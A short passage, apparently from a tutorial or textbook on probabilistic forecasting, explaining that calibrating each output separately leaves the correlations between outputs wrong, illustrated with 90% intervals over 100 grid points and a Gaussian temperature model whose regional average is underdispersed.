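Calibration also leaves the dependence between outputs unchanged, because its guarantee applies to each output separately. With correct 90% intervals at 100 grid points, the chance that all 100 contain the truth is 90% if the errors are perfectly correlated and about 1 in 38,000 if they are independent. In the earlier temperature example, a Gaussian head with independent draws had the correct standard deviation of 1 °C at each point, but its standard deviation for the regional average was 0.1 °C instead of 1 °C. The correct scaling factor is 1 for the single points and 10 for the average, so no common factor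 can correct both. The average can be calibrated separately, using its errors on held-out fields, but the sampled fields will still have the wrong correlations.
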